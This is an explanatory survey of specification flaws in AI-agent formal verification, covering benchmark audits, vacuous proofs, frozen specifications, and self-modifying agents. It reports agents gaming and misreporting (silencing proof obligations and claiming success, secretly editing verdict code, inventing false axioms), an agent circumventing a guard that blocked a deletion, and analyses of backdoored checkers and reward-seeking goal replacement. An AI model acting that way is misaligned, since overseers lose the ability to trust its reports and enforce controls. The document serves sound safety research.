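Comparator cannot match a definition that the task leaves for the solver to write, so it checks only the definition's name and type and that it uses only permitted axioms. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, gives the example of a task that asks for a number above 37, for which 38 is an acceptable answer. That is fine if any such number will do, but the tool cannot check whether the task's writer wanted something more. The documentation therefore says that another verifier, possibly a person, must always check solutions of this kind. Programs that agents write to a specification have the same limitation, since the checks confirm only the properties in the specification.

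### Proving that a specification is wrong

Restoring the original creates a difficulty when the original is faulty. An agent can't fix the fault, and its failure to prove an impossible specification looks like a lack of skill. Vero therefore accepts machine-checked proofs of three kinds of defect:

- The reference program p₀ violates at least one specification: ¬(S₁(p₀) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(p₀)).
- No program satisfies a particular specification S: ¬∃p S(p).
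- No program satisfies every specification in a group, although each is satisfiable alone.

The last two are statements about all programs, so Vero's specifications have to apply to an arbitrary program p to express them.

Ye and colleagues ran this audit while they were building the benchmark and checked each finding by hand against the source project. They confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 released repositories and repaired them before the tests. They also found six groups of specifications that no program could satisfy all at once.

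| Cause | Specifications | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| A definition changed meaning in translation | 18 | 3 |
| A necessary condition was missing | 17 | 6 |
| The reference program did not match | 2 | 1 |
| Two specifications contradicted each other | 1 | 1 |

Some of the 38 have a common cause, so they are not all separate mistakes. They are about 1.4% of the specifications, but this figure excludes the repositories that Ye and colleagues audited and never brought to release quality.

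The direct contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A function classifies each character, including the equals sign (code 61), which serves as padding at the end. One specification required the function to recognise 61 as padding, but another required it to reject several ranges of codes, including everything between 57 (the digit 9) and 65 (the letter A). No function can satisfy both. Human reviewers had missed the mistake and the specifications compiled without errors, but GPT-5.5 proved the contradiction in essentially one line. The repair excludes 61 from the rejected range.

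In a key-value store, a program that looks up data by key, three specifications about ordered lists allowed any comparison function, even one that doesn't behave like an ordering. GPT-5.5 refuted them by choosing a function that gives the same answer for every pair. If that answer is always "less than", for instance, the list 3, 3 counts as strictly increasing, although a strictly increasing list should contain no duplicates. Such a function makes a specification false, whereas the added ordering in the sorting example made one trivially true. The repair requires the comparison function to obey a few basic laws.

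Two AI systems carried out the audit. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had worked independently and every defect were equally easy to find, this overlap would suggest about 40 defects in total (33 × 30 / 25). The true total is probably higher, because a defect that is hard for one system to prove is likely to be hard for the other.

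Other audits suggest that attempting proofs exposes only some of the faults in a benchmark. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) identified 81 flawed reference specifications for verified programs in Lean. When three AI systems tried to prove programs correct against the references, they reported 44, 41 and 39 bugs, all in those 81 specifications. Trying to prove a reference equivalent to another specification of the same task exposed most of the flaws, but a few flawed references still passed, in some cases because both specifications were impossible to satisfy on some input. *WybeCoder* (2026) let agents prove that a specification was impossible instead of meeting it, and found 12 impossible specifications in Verina, an earlier benchmark of single functions.

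### Repairs that weaken

Repairing an impossible specification always weakens it. An impossible specification is equivalent to "false", which implies everything, so any satisfiable replacement is strictly weaker. The proof that no program could have met both original requirements distinguishes the Base64 repair from a suspicious edit, which might also add an exception to a requirement that a program was failing to meet.

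Such a proof shows that some weakening is necessary but not which one. A repository for bitmasks, which are rows of on-off bits, had seven faulty specifications. Three required the combination of two bitmasks to have the same length as the first, which fails if the second is shorter. Requiring the two bitmasks to have equal lengths fixed those. The other four compared the number of "on" bits with a 64-bit number, which is too small to hold the count for extremely long bitmasks. Ye and colleagues' first repair of these four was also wrong, and the second auditor rejected it. After correcting it, they proved that the reference program meets all seven repaired specifications. This proof shows that the repaired specifications can be met, but it would not reveal a repair that weakened a specification too much.

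The audit can't detect a specification that is too weak. Every program satisfies the specification "true", so none of the three kinds of proof works against it, and weakening a specification that passes the audit never makes it fail. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit shows only that specifications are satisfiable, not that they are correct or complete.

Some of the agents' programs show what the specifications leave out. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, using a well-known efficient algorithm whose reference version has 409 lines. Three of the four agents replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments for 20 workers, so the program would be useless in practice, but it meets all 19 specifications because none covers speed. It was also much easier to verify. When the agents had to verify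 the efficient algorithm, none proved more than 12 of the 19 specifications. Ye and colleagues don't regard the substitution as cheating, since the answers are right, and they point out that specifying speed would require a formal model of running time, which the source projects lack.

### Premises that prove anything

The Base64 specifications contradicted each other, so no program could meet them both. A contradiction among a theorem's premises, which is the proof-assistant version of antecedent failure, instead makes the theorem easy to prove. If the premises include both A and "not A", then "A or Q" follows from A for any statement Q, and Q follows from "A or Q" and "not A". Because the premises prove every conclusion, the theorem establishes nothing about the situation it seems to describe.

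*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) found an example in a mathematical problem that a language model had translated into Lean. The premise was that a certain determinant, a number computed from a grid of other numbers, equals D for all non-zero a, b and c. The conclusion was that D² = 154. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which equals 13 when a, b and c are all 1, and 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1. The premise therefore implies 13 = 12, from which any statement follows, including both D² = 154 and D² = 155. The model assigned to prove the theorem detected the inconsistency.

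A direct test for contradictory premises ignores the conclusion and tries to refute the premises. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) included this test among its automatic checks of five Lean mathematics benchmarks. The checks proved 398 defects across 13 released versions, including false statements, contradictory premises and unsafe axioms, but this total counts some defects more than once because many versions share problems. In one problem, the premises described the smallest period of a repeating sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period, but Lean could easily prove that a smaller number was a period.

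Ammanamanchi and colleagues also measured how faulty statements affect scores. They chose 20 statements that were impossible to prove, and two AI provers solved none of them. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can therefore produce a plausible score even though many of its problems are wrong.

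### Replacing the conclusion

In *Beyond LLM Judge* (October 2026), Mei and Douglas describe a different test. They were using AI agents to translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. Their test takes a theorem with a finished proof, replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement Q, about which Lean has no information, and recompiles the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the original conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict one another.

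Mei and Douglas's check resembles IBM's vacuity check, but its search is much narrower. A model checker covers every behaviour of the system, while their check retries a single proof. If that proof fails, the premises may still be contradictory.

The determinant problem shows how this can happen. Its theorem is vacuous however it is proved, but the check's result depends on the proof. One proof derives 13 = 12 and concludes that D² = 154. The same argument would also prove Q, so the check would flag it. Another proof sets b and c to 1 and a to 14 − √154, which makes the determinant exactly √154 and gives D² = 154 without any visible contradiction. This proof is also valid, but it does not prove Q, so it would fail to compile after the replacement and the check would report no problem.

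The case that led to the check involved the Fresnel integral, a function of complex numbers that arises in optics. The source describes its zeros, the points where it equals 0, in the quadrant where the real and imaginary parts are both positive, and numbers them by increasing absolute value, or distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed that a sequence of zeros contains every zero in the quadrant and that the real parts increase along the sequence.

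No such sequence exists. According to the source's formulas, the hundredth zero is near 19.97 + 0.07i, and later ones get closer and closer to the real axis. The function has a mirror symmetry, so swapping a zero's real and imaginary parts gives another zero, here near 0.07 + 19.97i. So some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. But a sequence with increasing real parts has to start with the smallest, and there is no smallest. The premises contradict each other, so the formula in the conclusion can be proved whether it is right or wrong.

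Every language-model judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the Lean version as a faithful translation, and the proof compiled. Among the methods they compared, only the replaced-conclusion check found the fault. The example is convincing because the two orderings sound so similar, but it is only one case, and Mei and Douglas designed the check around it.

A broader test used 20 statements with planted impossible premises. The vacuity check flagged none of them, while the language-model review flagged all 20. The check probably missed them because the replacement needs a finished proof, which the altered statements didn't have. The planted contradictions may also have been more obvious to a reader than the one about Fresnel zeros. So the check is most useful as an addition to review, for proofs that already exist.

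The check also raises false alarms, partly because Mei and Douglas combine it with a search for statements that Lean can prove trivially, and some correct statements have trivial proofs. On about 620 statements from six research projects, the combined vacuity check flagged 12, and 4 of those had real defects. Mei and Douglas accept false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, though they hope to reduce the number of false alarms. They also warn that the check can miss subtle cases of vacuity.

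A translation that covers fewer cases than its source, which Mei and Douglas describe as a common failure, can also pass. One formula in the reference work holds for every complex number that is not an integer. A Lean version that covered only the real numbers between 0 and 1 would still be true. Its premises would be consistent, its proof would depend on the conclusion, and numerical tests at sample points would agree with it. This is the same kind of weakening as adding "test_mode" to the request formula, except that the added condition sometimes holds. To notice it, somebody has to compare the cases the Lean version covers with those the source covers.

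## A verification project that froze its specifications

Vero's grader restores the original specifications after an agent has finished. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project that instead tried to stop agents from changing the specifications at all. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and program, about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed only the specifications, about 5,100 lines.

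The design responds to an earlier project, described in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026). In that project, an agent silenced proof obligations it could not meet and reported success. A new written rule stopped this, but the behaviour returned in a different form. In the new project, Philipp therefore assumes that any agent may be wrong or may try to get a passing verdict dishonestly.

### Checking a solver's answers

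Verifiers such as Verus leave most of the reasoning to another program, called a solver. The verifier writes formulas that describe ways for the program being verified to violate its specification. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for a formula, meaning that no assignment of values makes it true, the verifier treats that violation as impossible. The solver can support a "satisfiable" result by showing the values it found, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to inspect, so a bug in the solver can produce a false proof.

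A certificate solves this problem by listing the solver's reasoning in small steps. Suppose a formula requires all four of these clauses to be true:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The certificate lists the clauses used at each step, so a checker can follow the argument without having to find it.

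The agents wrote checkers for several kinds of certificate. For the simplest kind, they proved this theorem about a formula F and a certificate P:

the checker accepts P for F ⟹ F is unsatisfiable

Most kinds have two checkers, one generated from Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. Philipp used the checkers to certify all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed to verify 20 packages of Rust code, including the fast checkers. The project's testing also exposed bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

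One of those five solvers, Sundance, produced a valid proof of the wrong problem. The original problem states x = 1, withdraws that statement, and then states x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that x cannot be both 1 and 2. The simplest of the verified checkers accepts that proof because nothing in it is wrong. Philipp concludes that a checker has to read the original problem rather than rely on the solver's version.

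### Freezing after review

Agents also draft the specifications. Before a specification is frozen, other agents search it for counterexamples, and the person checks that it expresses what was intended. After that, a protection tool blocks the implementing agents from editing it. An agent that finds a specification unworkable may report a conflict and give evidence, but may not change the text to resolve it. This allows legitimate corrections without letting the agent that benefits from a weaker specification approve it.

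Before the freeze, one specification failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' own validation tool reported full success every time. This specification defines the meaning of a language that Verus uses internally before it calls the solver. In the fourth review, two trusted programs turned out to read the same text differently, so the project's tools had reported a false result as both validated and certified. Philipp calls this the strongest evidence for the design.

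Enforcing the freeze with a tool instead of an instruction also seems to matter. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) ran an early version of their system for 451 rounds with three rules. A program enforced the rule against changing the specification being proved, and that rule held throughout. The rules against inventing axioms and against breaking proofs in other modules were only in the agent's prompt. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the proof conditions, but an audit found 11 proofs that relied on invented axioms and 5 that had broken other modules. Ten of the 11 axioms were false.

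A project can also freeze too many specifications. In some later runs, Sun and colleagues asked the agent to write the intermediate specifications that connect low-level code to the library's public contracts, and at first they froze these too. One run stopped with 47 proofs unfinished, at least two of which were impossible because the agent's specifications were false. One specification lacked a precondition that a number be in its standard form. They then let the agent correct its intermediate specifications but kept the public contracts fixed.

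Adding a missing precondition weakens a specification, but here the weakening is safe because the verifier must prove that every caller meets the new precondition and that the unchanged public contracts still hold. If the agent weakens an intermediate specification too far, the proof of a public contract fails.

### The list of trusted parts

Each finished program in Philipp's project comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything its proof takes for granted. The list includes the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that translates Rust code, some programs that read input files, and the code that prints the final verdict. It also includes every assumption the agents left unproved, with a justification. A tool compares the assumptions in the code with the list and fails if they differ.

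An agent's evidence about its own work does not count. Before the project adopts any work, a separate agent rebuilds the programs from a clean state, repeats every check, and often writes a new counterexample to try.

### What the surviving mutants were

An automatic tool made 500 small changes to verified programs to test how much the specifications constrain the code. Of the resulting mutants, 492 compiled, and 396 of those (80.5%) failed verification. The other 96 passed, and an agent then sorted them by cause.

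| Why the mutant survived | Mutants |
|---|---|
| It only made a checker reject more, which the specification allows | 32 |
| It changed code whose output another program checks | 25 |
| It changed an example function with a weak or missing postcondition | 19 |
| It behaved the same as the original | 10 |
| It changed the code that reports the verdict | 5 |
| It changed an initial state that the specification leaves open | 5 |

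The five mutants of the verdict code showed that a checker could pass verification and still print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and six more mutants written by hand confirmed this. It was possible because the theorem covered the checker's decision but not its output. The agents extended the proof to cover the step from decision to output, and verification then killed all 23 mutants of that part. The proof still did not cover the few functions that print the verdict.

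Most of the other surviving mutants are harmless or affect only example code, but Philipp's programs would still fail a stricter rule that Hickey (2026) proposes in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, which plants bugs in a program and requires the proof to fail on every mutant. The rule is one of several automatic checks that Hickey's design runs before a person sees a proposed specification. Another requires a proof that at least one input meets the precondition and gives a result that meets the postcondition, which rules out contradictory preconditions. No specification could kill the ten mutants that behave like the original program, and because Hickey has not tested the design, it is unclear how the stricter rule would deal with them.

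### Planting defects to test the safeguards

Mutation testing examines the specifications, but an agent could also attack the tools that protect them. Philipp first told agents to try to deceive the project's checks. They mostly refused or stopped because of their safety training. However, one had already changed the code that prints the verdict, while reporting that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed list of planted defects, written by the agent that coordinated the project, and ran each one through the real checks.

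| Planted defect | Tried | Accepted before repair | Accepted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Fault in the translation into solver formulas | 39 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Vacuous test | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict from the trusted output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

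The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, including some of a kind that two unverified checkers accept. All 14 defects that got through did so via the ordinary code and procedures around the checkers. The tool that protects frozen specifications recognised only some ways of editing a file, and the tool that looks for unproved assumptions missed some assumptions. Nothing checked for vacuous tests, and nothing prevented changes to the code that prints the verdict. Philipp also found that no rule required the translation check, which had stopped all 39 planted faults. It had run only because the agents were told to run it.

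So the freeze was much weaker in practice than on paper. Three attempts are too few to estimate how often an edit would succeed, but one successful edit to a frozen specification makes every later proof against it worthless.

### Tests that cannot fail

A vacuous test, the testing counterpart of a vacuous proof, passes whether or not the program works. People and agents also write such tests by accident. In Philipp's project, the agent that integrated the work once compared two sets of files using the wrong file names. The comparison found no files, so it found no differences and passed. The agent noticed the mistake and reported it.

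*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, describes 14 vacuous tests in its own project's test suite. Three were supposed to test security guards, but still passed after the tools those guards protected had been disabled. The tests passed because the list of items they checked was empty. A scanner written to find this fault caught only one of its two common forms.

Weak tests are common in code written by agents. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that coding agents made to test files between December 2024 and July 2025, and 80.2% contained only weak checks or no explicit check. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a change may add to a file that already has good checks. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67% depending on the agent. A weak check isn't necessarily vacuous,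 since it may still catch a crash or a missing value.

After the repair, the tool in Philipp's project flags the seven planted forms of vacuous test. It examines only the text of a test, so it cannot detect whether a test with a genuine check ever runs the part of the program that matters.

A positive control tests this directly. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build the software that runs coding agents, tests that an agent cannot read files outside its own folder. The test passes if the outside file's contents never appear, but that also happens if the reading tool is broken. The benchmark therefore runs a positive control, a second test in the same setting that checks that the tool can read files. If the control fails, the original test counts as failed too. This resembles the interesting witness from IBM's vacuity check, which showed the engineer a behaviour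 in which a request occurred.

### New variants and shared privileges

The zeros in the last column of the table are weak evidence. Philipp used this catalogue to repair the safeguards and then ran the same catalogue again, so the result shows only that the repairs stop the defects they were written for.

The history of the verdict code suggests that new variants could succeed. The catalogue first contained one defect of this kind, and the first repair stopped it. An outside reviewer then wrote two variants, and both passed. A broader repair now stops all three, but nobody has reported trying a fourth. Philipp says the repaired tools still only approximate what they are meant to protect. Sun and colleagues likewise say their own safeguards cover only the failures they were designed for.

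The safeguards in Philipp's project run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them or alter the records they use to detect changes. In the threat model, Philipp therefore lists the safeguards among the trusted parts and claims only that they stop the attacks tested.

An agent may try to work around a safeguard even when it has no plan to weaken a specification. During legitimate cleanup after the experiment, the coordinating agent tried to delete leftover work from one of the attacks, and a guard blocked the deletion. The agent treated this as an obstacle to get around and tried another method, which a separate permission system also blocked.

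Keeping the reference copy where the agent cannot access it is more reliable. Vero grades a clean copy, and Sun and colleagues compare the specification with a snapshot that the agent cannot alter. Philipp proposes isolating the agents from the safeguards and having an outside party sign approved versions, but leaves both for future work.

### A specification that allows any rejection

Philipp describes one attack that would pass every automatic check even if all the safeguards worked perfectly. The theorem about the simplest checker is a soundness theorem, which guarantees that the formula is unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts but guarantees nothing when it rejects. A checker with a hidden trigger that makes it reject certain valid proofs would therefore still satisfy its frozen specification.

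In the extreme case, a checker rejects everything and so satisfies the theorem vacuously. A vacuity check would flag that checker, but it would not flag one that accepts even a single proof. The project also tests the checker on 14 examples and a set of benchmarks. These tests would expose a checker that rejects everything, but probably not one whose fault is rarely triggered.

Mutation testing does reveal this freedom. Soundness-only specifications permit all 32 surviving mutants that only made a checker reject more. But mutation testing cannot distinguish harmful rejections from acceptable ones, because the specification permits both.

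Leaving rejection unspecified is an ordinary design choice. *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* also proves only soundness for a checker of the same kind of certificate. Lammich considers completeness, the guarantee that a checker accepts every valid proof, less interesting because the solver may fail to produce a valid proof anyway, and relies on testing with many benchmarks instead. This is reasonable if the main danger is accepting a false proof and a wrongful rejection only wastes time, but less so if somebody could gain by blocking particular results.

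A completeness theorem would rule out the hidden trigger, because the checker would then have to accept every valid proof and reject every proof about a satisfiable formula. Its verdict could vary only for faulty proofs of unsatisfiable formulas, where accepting does no harm. Even then, the theorem would cover only the verdict. A checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere would satisfy both theorems, so the specification would also need a requirement about other outputs. Philipp did not build either kind of backdoor, and the argument is based on what the theorem states and what each safeguard examines.

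*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, an essay on security, argues more optimistically that an attacker cannot make a verified program run arbitrary code if its specification forbids at least one possible behaviour. Arbitrary code could violate the specification, so the proof would have failed. In the certificate checker, for example, arbitrary code could accept a false proof, which the theorem forbids. The argument does not cover a backdoor that stays within the specification, such as one that only rejects proofs.

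### Integrity and adequacy

Philipp distinguishes the integrity of a specification from its adequacy. A specification has integrity if nobody has changed it without permission since the review, and it is adequate if it expresses what people want. Freezing protects only integrity, so if the reviewers approve a specification that mistakenly leaves rejection open, the freeze preserves that error.

In Philipp's earlier project, an error passed verification without any tampering. An agent wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two values in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered that calculation, so freezing the specifications would have made no difference. Testing the program against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, exposed the error immediately. The two sides appeared to connect correctly,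 but the first encrypted message failed.

The later project tests some specifications in a similar way. For one type of solver, the agents calculated the answers their specification gives for 958 small programs, and all of them matched an existing solver's. This is good evidence that the specification is correct for those programs, but only if the existing solver is right about them.

Ordinary tests can also help decide which gaps in a specification matter. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu look for mutants that still verify but fail the project's own tests. One of their examples is a function that should add 1 to every number in a list. Its specification requires each number in the result to be one more than the corresponding input, but does not mention the length of the list. A mutant that also drops the last number still verifies, but it fails a test that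 compares the whole list. The disagreement suggests the specification omits something its writers wanted.

Ji and Xu confirmed 13 such gaps in the specifications of the Diem payment network and 21 in those of Amazon's s2n security software, although formal verification specialists had written both. The method, if applied to Philipp's checker, would flag a mutant that verifies but rejects a valid benchmark proof. That would point to the missing completeness requirement without anyone needing to find a hidden trigger.

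Such comparisons work best when different people or systems wrote the specification, the program and the tests. The agents in Philipp's project all came from one family of models, and nearly all were the same model, so they could share a misunderstanding even though they worked separately. This matters less for proofs, because the two checkers' proofs depend on different verification tools. No such tool checks a specification, so if the drafting and reviewing agents misread a standard in the same way, only the human reviewer could catch the error.

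## The Gödel machine and agents that can rewrite their own goals

Vero and Philipp's project both depend on a specification that the agents are not supposed to control. The Gödel machine, by contrast, can rewrite even its goal and the procedure that checks its rewrites, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is useful (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*). Its only protection against a weakened goal is its rule for adopting rewrites.

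The machine's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible situation. A system either satisfies a specification or violates it, so any specification can be written as a utility function that is 1 for behaviours that satisfy it and 0 for all others. Weakening the specification changes some of the 0s to 1s, and the specification "true" corresponds to the function that is always 1.

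### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine's software, p, does two jobs at once. One part interacts with the environment, for example by steering a robot, while the other searches for proofs. In Schmidhuber's typical case, utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the last step of its life, T:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, including its memory; Env is the state of the environment; r(t) is the reward at step t; and E is the expected value.

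The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and the ways the environment may respond. It tries pairs of a candidate program, called switchprog, and a proof about that program. It can add a line to a proof only if the line is an axiom, an observation of the machine's own memory, or a valid inference from earlier lines.

The search succeeds when a proof ends in a target theorem, which states that running switchprog at a particular time t₁ gives higher utility than not running it:

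u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a bit of memory that starts at 0. If the machine finds a target theorem before t₁, it sets the bit to 1 and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite all of p.

The right-hand side includes the value of further searching, because a machine that leaves the bit at 0 may find a better rewrite later. Suppose the present program would earn 50 if it never changed, a candidate would earn 60, and further searching would lead to an expected 70. The target theorem for this candidate is then false, because 60 is less than 70. So if the machine does find a proof, switching now is better than waiting for any alternative. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent.

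The left-hand side also covers the whole future, including any rewrites the new program will make. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the worry that a harmless first change could lead to destructive later ones.

Like any test based on proof, this one misses some good changes, either because no proof exists or because the machine lacks the time or memory to find one.

### Letting the old goal judge the new one

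Schmidhuber allows the machine to change even its utility function and target theorem, but only if the new ones are provably better according to the old ones. One objection he answers is that the machine might adopt a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards. It has no reason to do so, because the present utility function appears on both sides of the target theorem.

For example, suppose the present utility function gives a reward of 1 for each request that the machine acknowledges at the next step, and a proposed function gives a reward of 1 at every step regardless. A machine with the proposed function would have no reason to acknowledge requests. The present function assigns that future a lower value, so the machine can't prove from true axioms that the change is an improvement.

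This rule is stricter than the old-specification test because the utility function covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, including the damage that a weakened goal would do in later rounds.

The rule gives no protection if the initial goal is already weak. In the extreme case, the initial utility function is constant, so the two sides of the target theorem are always equal. The machine can then never prove that one is greater, and it never rewrites itself. But Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem that replaces > with ≥ and so accepts any change that provably does not make things worse. With a constant utility function, that theorem is true of every candidate, so the machine can adopt the first program it tries, however bad.

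A partly weak goal causes subtler problems. Suppose the utility function rewards the machine for saving power and for acknowledging each request at any time before the end of its life. If waiting saves power, a rewrite that postpones every acknowledgement to the last possible moment is provably better. Comparing the goals before and after the rewrite would not expose this problem, because the goal has not changed.

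Another gap is that the global optimality theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose one of them states that the device never enters test mode, and the goal includes a requirement that applies only in test mode. In every future the axioms allow, dropping that requirement does no harm. Schmidhuber's utility function accounts for the resources that computation uses, so a shorter goal that needs slightly less computation could be provably better. The machine would then remove the requirement because the axioms make it vacuous. If an engineer later used test mode, the device would run without the protection that the requirement was meant to provide.

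A false axiom about the machine's inputs can do more damage. The machine may add observations of its own memory, including its inputs, to a proof as theorems. If an axiom rules out a certain input and that input arrives, the observation contradicts the axiom. The machine can then prove the target theorem for any program, just as the contradictory premises in the determinant problem allowed a proof of any value of D². Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions. For example, an axiom that gives an input a 1% chance is compatible with that input arriving.

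The rule also permits the machine to delete its proof searcher. Schmidhuber expects this to be uncommon, since speeding up the searcher will usually be more useful than removing it. In some environments, though, the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible, and searching for proofs only wastes time. Deleting the searcher is then an improvement under the old goal. But if the axioms were wrong about the environment, the machine can no longer prove that it should do something else.

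A proof of benefit also depends on the utility function's time horizon. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that adopt a change when they can prove it immediately raises their utility. One example is an agent that classifies points on a line using a polynomial and may keep raising the polynomial's degree. With 100 training points, a polynomial of degree 99 can match any labels, even random ones. Each increase may improve the fit to the training data, but the agent eventually loses any guarantee that it will classify new points well.

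Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that such a guarantee survives exactly when there is a limit on the flexibility of all the models the agent could reach. They therefore propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the model's flexibility below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. Their result is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, because his utility function covers the machine's whole future. It shows that a valid proof of improvement gives little assurance if the utility function covers only the near future.

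### Three ways to value the future

Schmidhuber built in a rule that his machine must judge any change to its goal by the old goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent that maximises utility would protect its goal without such a rule. Their agents don't need proofs, because they know what each modification does.

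At each step t, the agent chooses both an action in the world and its utility function for the next step, uₜ₊₁, then receives an observation. (In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions.) A utility function gives each history a value between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each further step into the future by a factor γ, also between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues measure the agent's performance by its original utility function, u₁.

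Write hₖ for everything that has happened in the world up to step k. The three kinds of agent differ in how they value a choice at step t:

- Hedonistic: E_same[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]
- Ignorant: E_same[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]
- Realistic: E_new[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]

Each sum runs over all steps k from t onwards. E_same is the expected value if the agent's present policy kept choosing every action, regardless of any modifications. E_new takes into account that a modified agent chooses its own actions. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step, while the other two use their present function throughout.

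Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent.

**Hedonistic agents modify themselves.** Let u′ be the utility function that is always 1. A policy that installs u′ at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever the agent does in the world. The discounted utilities then sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total because no utility exceeds 1. An equivalent theorem holds if the agent correctly predicts how its modified successors will act, so foresight alone does not stop it from replacing its goal.

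**Ignorant agents may modify themselves.** An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world but make different self-modifications. It therefore has no incentive to change its goal or to avoid a change that would ruin its later behaviour.

**Realistic agents make only safe modifications.** If a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions according to u₁ in the situations the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent is considering a successor that would act worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, adopting this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the current policy. An optimal policy therefore won't choose it, and the same argument applies at each later step.

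Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent uses the command, but a realistic agent does not, because its current utility function assigns higher utility to winning and its successor would have no reason to win.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, and Bill Hibbard later proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Hibbard's result offers limited reassurance because it also holds for ignorant agents. Safety depends on every optimal policy being harmless, which Everitt and colleagues prove only for realistic agents.

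### A two-step example

Suppose an agent runs for two steps and receives a request at each. If it tries to acknowledge a request, it succeeds with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't try, it always fails. The original function u₁ gives 1 for a step with an acknowledgement and 0 for a step without one. Let γ be 0.9.

At the first step, the agent tries to acknowledge the request and also decides whether to keep u₁ or install u′, which always equals 1. Trying and not trying are equally good under u′, so we assume an agent with u′ doesn't try.

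| Agent | Value of keeping u₁ | Value of installing u′ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 | installs u′ |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.80 | keeps u₁ |

Any agent that installs u′ scores only 0.80 under u₁. The hedonistic agent does not count this as a loss because it evaluates the result with u′. The ignorant agent still values acknowledgements at the second step but wrongly predicts that it will keep trying to send them. The realistic agent avoids both errors.

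The result for the realistic agent assumes that an agent with u′ stops trying. If it kept trying out of indifference, both options would be worth 1.52, and the realistic agent might install u′ after all. That would be harmless according to u₁, since the agent's behaviour would stay the same. But anyone who inspected the agent's goal would find it empty, which the theorem allows because it covers only the agent's behaviour and not the text of its goal.

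The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. Suppose test mode begins only when the agent switches it on, and the agent never will. A realistic agent may then adopt a successor that behaves badly in test mode. If an engineer later found a way to force the device into that mode, the theorem would not rule out the bad behavior.

### Assumptions and objections

In the model, an agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but it strengthens the result about realistic agents, because they refrain even when nothing stops them. The other assumptions are more favourable to the agent, which starts with an optimal policy and knows exactly how each modification will affect its later choices. Everitt and colleagues suggest that future work should replace this knowledge with an ability to learn what modifications do. Until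 an agent has learned this, it may make the same mistake as an ignorant one.

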